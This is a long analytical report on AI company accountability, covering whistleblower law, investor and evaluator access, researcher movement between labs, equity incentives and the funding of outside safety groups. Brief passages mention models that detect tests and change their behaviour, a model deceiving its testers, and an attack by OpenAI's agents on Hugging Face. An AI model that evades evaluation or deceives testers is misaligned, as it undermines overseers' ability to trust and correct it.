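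SB 53 protects safety staff who report dangers that break no law, but the danger must be specific and substantial and arise from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A researcher who thought a safety team had too few chips, as Jan Leike did, would struggle to meet that standard. An engineer outside the safety teams would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected illegality. SB 53 also requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns and monthly updates on the company's response.

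EU law protects many more people, but only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has broken the rules. Safety concerns can meet this condition because the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, so hiding such an incident could itself be a breach. Geography limits the protection more, because most of the leading companies' researchers work in the United States, and Google DeepMind's main office is in London, outside the EU.

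California has also addressed vague justifications like the one OpenAI gave for GPT-4. Under SB 53, a company can black out parts of its required safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an official who suspects a company has labelled an embarrassing result a trade secret can ask for the original.

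### What investors can see

An investor may have access to research that an AI company keeps from the public. Under their October 2025 agreement, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's research until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has built AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first. The agreement defines this research as "confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", according to Fortune. The companies' announcement said the research also includes models meant only for internal use. The Federal Trade Commission's staff had already found similar access to methods and business information in other partnerships.

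OpenAI gives Microsoft, which trains competing models, access to methods that it withholds from independent safety researchers. Microsoft paid for this access, and a contract can restrict how it uses them. Still, the arrangement weakens the claim that competition makes wider access impossible. If OpenAI can protect its methods while sharing them with Microsoft, it can probably protect them while showing them to a few auditors who have no competing product.

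Microsoft's access could also make it a useful check on OpenAI, because it has the expertise to notice a dangerous model before the public hears of it. But Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so a public warning would damage its investment. It also initially denied the tests in India, which gives little reason to rely on it.

### What a stock market listing reveals

Anthropic's listing made many of its contracts and accounts public. But securities law requires a company to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, which often leaves out what matters to everyone else. A company would probably have to disclose a theft of its model weights, because that could ruin the business, but it might never have to disclose a worrying test result on an unreleased model. Chakravorti found that Anthropic's 240,000-word prospectus mentions overreliance on AI only once and never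 mentions the loss of skills it can cause. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harms to people who own no shares. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report on how they serve the public, but he thinks Anthropic describes its efforts rather than its results.

A stock market listing can also make a company more cautious about what it says. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that, under the main anti-fraud rule, shareholders can sue over an omission only if it makes something the company said misleading. A company that publishes an incomplete account of a danger may therefore face more legal risk than one that publishes nothing, unless another rule requires it to disclose the danger.

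A listing also brings a company's employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects those who report suspected fraud against shareholders, whether or not they work on safety. If Anthropic told investors that a safeguard worked when its engineers knew it didn't, an engineer could report it as a securities matter. The act would not protect someone whose only complaint was that the company was being reckless.

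### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can look for problems that no investor has asked about. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

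Evaluators in these arrangements have less power and independence than bank examiners. A bank examiner has legal powers, and the bank cannot end the inspection. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and an evaluator that expects to need another invitation has a reason to be tactful. Working at both companies might give METR some independence, since it could lose access to one and still work with the other. But one small organisation's mistakes or blind spots could then affect what the public learns about both.

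Delays could matter more than redactions. If OpenAI asked for a three-month delay and the evaluators agreed, their report might appear after millions of people had already started using the model. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a security flaw that engineers are still fixing, but much harder to justify when it describes a model that deceives its testers.

Even complete access has limits. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts today's frontier models with a statistical program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The program's formula is a trade secret, but any competent statistician could check it if a court ordered its release. Recent AI models can detect a test and change their behaviour, so an evaluator with all the weights and training records may still not know what a model will do outside the test. Rost bases this on one person's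 assessment of six cases and offers it as a hypothesis. If it is right, a company may be unable to disclose some of the most important safety problems because it has not found them.

The evaluators have not had long to prove themselves. In late November, the public learned from employees who had spoken to Axios that staff at both companies doubted their strongest internal models were safe to release. Evaluators could make their reports easier to trust by stating how long the company delayed each one, how many passages it removed, and whether it did so to protect a method or to prevent misuse. They could also insist that a company always disclose that a safety problem exists, even if it removes the details.

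## Where AI researchers work and what moves them

AI companies can redact contracts and delay papers, but researchers who change jobs still know how their former employer trained its models. This is one reason the companies compete so hard for staff. Where researchers work also matters for safety, because the people who work with a model every day are the most likely to notice that it is dangerous and to object to its release.

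### From universities to companies

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks where people with new AI doctorates from the United States and Canada work. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) quotes comparable figures from an earlier edition.

| Where new AI doctorates went | 2011 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 40.9% | 70.7% | 62.8% |
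| Universities | 41.6% | 20.0% | 31.6% |

Companies' share of new doctorates has fallen since 2022, even though they hired slightly more of them, 288 in 2024 compared with 280 in 2022. Universities' hires rose from 79 to 145 over the same period. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the story of a "brain drain" from universities, but the survey covers only first jobs. It doesn't count professors who resign or young researchers who leave a university post after two years.

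Universities have lost far more ground in building models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, and universities produced one without a company's help. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42. The count comes from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, so it may miss some models, but the gap is too wide for a few omissions to matter.

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) traced the shift of AI research towards companies, using doctoral surveys, conference papers and records of large models. Companies' share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and the number of AI professors they hired away each year grew eightfold after 2006. Access to computing power explains much of this shift. In Canada, academics' demand for AI chips on the national research platform had grown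 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only about a fifth of it. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US federal government once allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) used the affiliations listed on research papers to estimate how long academics stayed before moving to a company. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, they found that academics with more citations, and those who worked on deep learning, the technique behind today's models, were more likely to move. Compared with similar academics who stayed, those who moved saw their citations rise at first, then decline as they spent longer in industry. Companies keeping more of their findings private could explain the decline, but some of the movers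 may have switched from research to products.

Roughly 220 AI professors at North American universities took jobs in industry between 2004 and 2018, some of them part-time. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) found that students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the departing professors had tenure, taught at top universities or worked on deep learning. Gofman and Jin tested whether a local downturn could explain the pattern and thought it unlikely. Their best explanation is that the students learned less about AI. These departures might reduce the supply of safety researchers in the same way, but nobody has measured that.

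The departures continued in July 2026, when Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Both had worked on testing whether language models are trustworthy, so universities lost independent testers as well as teachers. Joey Gonzalez, a professor at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who take leave to work at AI companies to stay there. He said that after using a company's computers, he would find it very hard to return to research with students who have so little equipment.

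### Moves between companies

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to map job changes in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. In 2022 the top tenth of recruiting firms hired 73.0% of the AI workers who moved between firms, up from 55.8% in 2010. Hiring of other workers was more concentrated, at about 83%. The leading AI recruiters also changed more often. In the United States, about 73% of the firms at the centre of the AI network kept that position from one year to the next, compared with about 91% in the network for other workers.

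Li and colleagues counted anyone whose job title or description contained an AI term, and the ten U.S. firms they found most central include Walmart and General Motors. Their data also end in 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. The data show that AI hiring became more concentrated, but they provide little information about the much smaller group of people who can train a frontier model.

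The venture capital firm SignalFire's 2025 *State of Talent Report* used public job profiles to estimate how many employees were still at a company two years after joining.

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. This is probably partly because Anthropic was small and growing fast, so it was hiring many people and had few employees who could leave.

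Google has since lost some of its best-known researchers. In one week of June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, left for Anthropic (Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese report on the competition for staff, says Anthropic also recruited an xAI co-founder, the head of Microsoft's AI platform and two of Jumper's colleagues. In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, left after 27 years and took three senior researchers with him.

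Google is richer than OpenAI or Anthropic, so money alone does not explain these moves. They also only partly fit the worry that large technology firms will gather all the talent. Google is losing people, though some of them go to Anthropic, which it partly owns.

Private ownership doesn't prevent researchers from leaving either. DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 model lists nearly 300 authors and marks ten core researchers as having left, according to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026). Others went to Tencent, Xiaomi and ByteDance. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called keeping the team together perhaps the company's only serious challenge.

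### Computers, shares and contracts

Researchers want computing power almost as much as pay. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that the people he was recruiting asked to manage as few people and have as much computing power as possible. A company can therefore drive out a safety team without cutting anyone's salary, by giving the computing power to other teams. Jan Leike complained that OpenAI had allocated it this way.

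Most of a senior researcher's pay is in shares that vest over several years, commonly four, often with an initial "cliff" period in which nothing vests. In an invented example, a researcher joins a company when its shares are worth $20 and receives 40,000 of them, an $800,000 grant that vests evenly over four years after a one-year cliff. The researcher leaves after 18 months, when the price is $83.

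- **Vested:** 18/48 of the grant, or 15,000 shares, worth $1,245,000.
- **Given up:** the other 25,000 shares, worth $2,075,000.

Leaving would have cost $500,000 at the original share price, and it now costs four times as much because the price has risen. Somebody who resigned a month before the vesting cliff would lose all 40,000 shares, worth $3.32 million.

A rival company can offset a researcher's loss of $2 million in unvested shares by offering $2 million of its own, but a university, a government institute or a small nonprofit can't. Vesting therefore does little to stop researchers from joining a competitor, but it strongly discourages them from moving to the organisations that are supposed to examine AI companies.

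Companies have recently shortened the time new employees must wait before their equity starts to vest. OpenAI cut the wait from a year to six months in 2025 and then abolished it, according to the Wall Street Journal. The change should help OpenAI recruit because joining is less risky, but it also lets new employees who dislike what they see leave sooner and forfeit less equity.

OpenAI used retention payments to keep established staff. The Verge reported in August 2025 that the company had promised special awards to about 1,000 researchers and engineers. The awards were to be paid over two years and were worth millions of dollars for the most sought-after employees. Two months earlier, Sam Altman had complained that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

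OpenAI and Anthropic have both let staff sell vested shares without waiting for a public listing. OpenAI's employees sold $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion in February 2026, and that buyers had trouble finding anyone willing to sell. The prospect of a sale gives researchers a reason to stay and keep quiet, but after selling they can afford to resign on principle. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so the company will not learn until then how many have stayed in order to sell.

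Contracts can also delay moves between companies, depending on where researchers live. Almost all non-compete agreements are unenforceable in California, so a researcher in San Francisco can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days. British courts will enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some London staff to non-competes of up to a year, on full pay. A year is a long time in AI, and some of those staff said the wait made them less attractive to other employers. DeepMind said it used such terms selectively.

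#### Money and mission

Dario Amodei has warned colleagues that more and more recruits come to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission, according to 新智元. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reports that the company now asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The question probably filters out few people, because anyone who wants the job can guess the right answer.

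The mix of staff matters more at Anthropic than at most companies, because employees can join the founders in overruling the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Any recruit who came for the money might vote against a costly delay. Anthropic has grown quickly, so many of the employees who can vote joined when the shares were already valuable. Their shares have had less time to grow in value, but they may also feel less attached to the company's original purpose.

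### Deals that hire a whole team

In a hire-and-license deal, a large firm hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, and Google later made two larger ones. In a variation, Meta bought nearly half of a company and hired its chief executive.

| Deal | Reported price | Who moved | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
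| Character.AI and Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 researchers | Gave up training its own large models and kept its chatbot app |
| Scale AI and Meta, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and some colleagues | Lost major customers and cut about 14% of its staff |
| Windsurf and Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive Varun Mohan and about 40 others | Cognition bought it within days |

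Shazeer had founded Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas after Google refused to release a chatbot they had built there. Google later paid $2.7 billion to bring him back, pay off Character.AI's investors and license its technology. He left for OpenAI less than two years after returning, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). Even a very large payment did not ensure that he would stay, though Google kept the licence and whatever he had contributed to Gemini.

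The deal left Character.AI with millions of users, many of them teenagers, but without the people who had designed its models. Two months later, a mother in Florida sued the company and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of Character.AI's chatbots. Other families also sued. The boy died before the deal, so the loss of staff cannot have caused his death, but the company had to work out how to protect children without most of its leading researchers. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

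Windsurf, which made a coding tool, agreed to sell itself to OpenAI for about $3 billion. The sale collapsed, reportedly because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology, which competed with Microsoft's own coding product. If so, an investor's rights helped decide where a team of researchers ended up. Google then hired Windsurf's leaders, leaving about 250 other employees at a company with no chief executive. Cognition, a rival, bought the rest of the company and promised every employee a share of the proceeds. Three weeks later, Cognition laid off 30 of them and offered the others money to leave.

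Meta's stake in Scale AI gave it no voting rights. Scale's main business was preparing training data, and some of its customers were Meta's competitors, who did not want Meta to learn what they were working on. OpenAI stopped using Scale, and Google, its largest customer, made plans to leave. Meta hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its new superintelligence laboratory, but the deal badly damaged Scale's business.

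Such deals can help researchers whose company is running out of money by giving them access to far more chips, and investors recover their stake. The people left behind carry most of the risk, and the start-up's safety promises may lapse when the people who knew how to keep them leave. Early employees at other start-ups may also become more reluctant to accept shares in place of salary if buyers can hire founders separately.

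### Start-ups founded by researchers who leave

Departing researchers can also start their own companies, often with very little to show investors. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026. Two months later he was raising money for a company valued at $2 billion that had no product, revenue or announced name. Tencent was among the backers.

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, or SSI, in June 2024 with a plan to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. He promised that its work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Investors accepted those terms and valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, evidence that at least some of them will fund research with no revenue in sight. They have not yet had to wait long, though. SSI's investors include Alphabet and Nvidia, and it rents Google's chips. Three months after the April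 funding round, Meta hired away SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

Google failed to persuade Dean to stay, so it planned to buy a stake in his new company, Discovery Loop, and supply its cloud computing. Nvidia has backed Core Automation, founded by OpenAI's former research vice-president Jerry Tworek. Researchers who leave a big company no longer answer to its managers, but they still need chips, and one or more of the same few firms usually becomes their supplier and shareholder.

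Money does not keep founders at these start-ups either. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, raised $2 billion in 2025 and then lost four co-founders in a year. One was Lilian Weng, who resigned on 27 July 2026, citing exhaustion. Two days later, reports said she had returned to OpenAI, where she had been vice-president for research and safety, to lead research on recursive self-improvement.

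### Where safety researchers go

Few people work on AI safety. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked on it full-time, 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and other non-technical jobs. His estimate is rough and misses many academics. Even so, Anthropic alone now employs almost nine times as many people as he found doing technical safety research.

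When a field is that small, a few resignations can empty a team. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained. The people who left OpenAI that year went in very different directions:

| Person | Work at OpenAI | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, led superalignment with Leike | Founded SSI |
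| Jan Leike | Led superalignment with Sutskever | Joined Anthropic to lead similar research |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, worked on alignment | Joined Anthropic, then Thinking Machines six months later |
| Miles Brundage | Advised on readiness for AGI | Founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits |
| Lilian Weng | Vice-president for research and safety | Co-founded Thinking Machines, then returned to OpenAI |
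| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Founded a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress |

OpenAI broke up Brundage's team when he left, as it had broken up the superalignment team in May. Safety researchers have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but some have also left Anthropic. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run its preparations for dangerous capabilities. The same month Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned, writing in a public letter that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

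Some of these moves clearly spread knowledge. When Leike joined Anthropic, its alignment research gained an experienced leader. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had also worked at OpenAI and later evaluated its models from outside. People who have seen how a company tests its models know what outside evaluators should ask.

However, the company they leave may become less careful. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which removes its most effective critics. This could plausibly happen at an AI company. A company can learn safety methods from published papers without hiring anyone from a rival, but it depends on its own staff to raise objections when it discusses a release.

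That loss is smaller if managers were ignoring the critic, who might have achieved little by staying. Leike's team, for example, was already struggling to get chips. A job change can also limit the loss by spreading a useful method, and may sometimes be the only way to spread it because companies publish less than they used to. A departure probably does the most harm when the person still had some influence and goes to a job where they can no longer affect any company's decisions.

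Some of OpenAI's critics stayed at the company after others left in 2024. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers pressing their own employers for change, and staff from several companies signed the July 2026 petition for a possible slowdown. Frontier researchers are hard to replace, which makes them rich and also lets them argue with managers in a way that most employees can't, though only while they remain employed.

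### Who pays the outside safety groups

Researchers who want to work on safety without joining an AI company usually depend on donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), set up by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. Governments have their own safety institutes, but Berger said they had found it hard to keep staff.

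OpenAI asked two groups, including Redwood, to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. He and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The move removes their personal financial interest, but money for charity can still depend on Anthropic's value. Berger insists that Coefficient is "not the Anthropic Foundation", and nobody has shown that Redwood investigated OpenAI more harshly because of the stake.

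Anthropic's listing will make such conflicts much more common. Its founders have pledged to give away equity that was worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund and matches employees' gifts of stock with Class N shares. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* points out that other shareholders bear part of the cost. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the largest charities in the world. Much of the money will go to global health and animal welfare, but safety groups are small enough that even a minor share would transform them.

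Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny is turning into a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations. If a damning report on Claude lowered Anthropic's share price by 5%, the founders' pledge would lose $5.6 billion, more than 150 times Redwood's grant. Even an honest evaluator could notice that. The funding would also shrink in a crash, when struggling companies might be most tempted to cut their own safety work.

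Donors could influence the field without making threats. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that Anthropic's staff will give mostly to groups whose work suits the company, such as those that improve its tests or models, and little to groups that want it to stop, such as PauseAI. Effective altruism, a movement to find the most useful ways to give, has many supporters at Anthropic and in the safety groups. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, has acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of money for the nonprofits that might review it. Still, thousands of people will decide separately where to give, and some may deliberately support the company's critics.

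Safety groups have different rules about taking money from AI companies and their employees. METR told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it is stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from the companies' employees.

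Anthropic states in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates. A safety group that received matched Class N stock and kept it would not meet that standard. The group could meet it by selling the shares at once, or by taking the gift in cash through a fund that had already sold them, but it would still know that next year's money was likely to come from the same source.

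Paying evaluators directly creates a more obvious conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that the company itself says pooled or government funding would be better. A pool need not be expensive, since a levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised $17 million, nearly half of Redwood's grant. If every frontier company had to contribute and an independent body chose the evaluators, no company could punish a critical report by withdrawing its money.

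Pooled funding would not change who the evaluators are. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how the same people move among evaluators, AI companies and their donors. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then directed AI grants at Longview Philanthropy. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from examining Anthropic.

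Strict versions of those rules might leave hardly anyone qualified to do the work, since most people who understand frontier models learned about them at an AI company or alongside people who worked at one. A more realistic rule would require evaluators to publish their donors, shareholdings and recent employers, and would exclude them from reviews in which they have a close personal tie. Governments could widen the pool of evaluators by paying enough to keep their own experts, though they would be competing with companies whose staff own shares worth millions.
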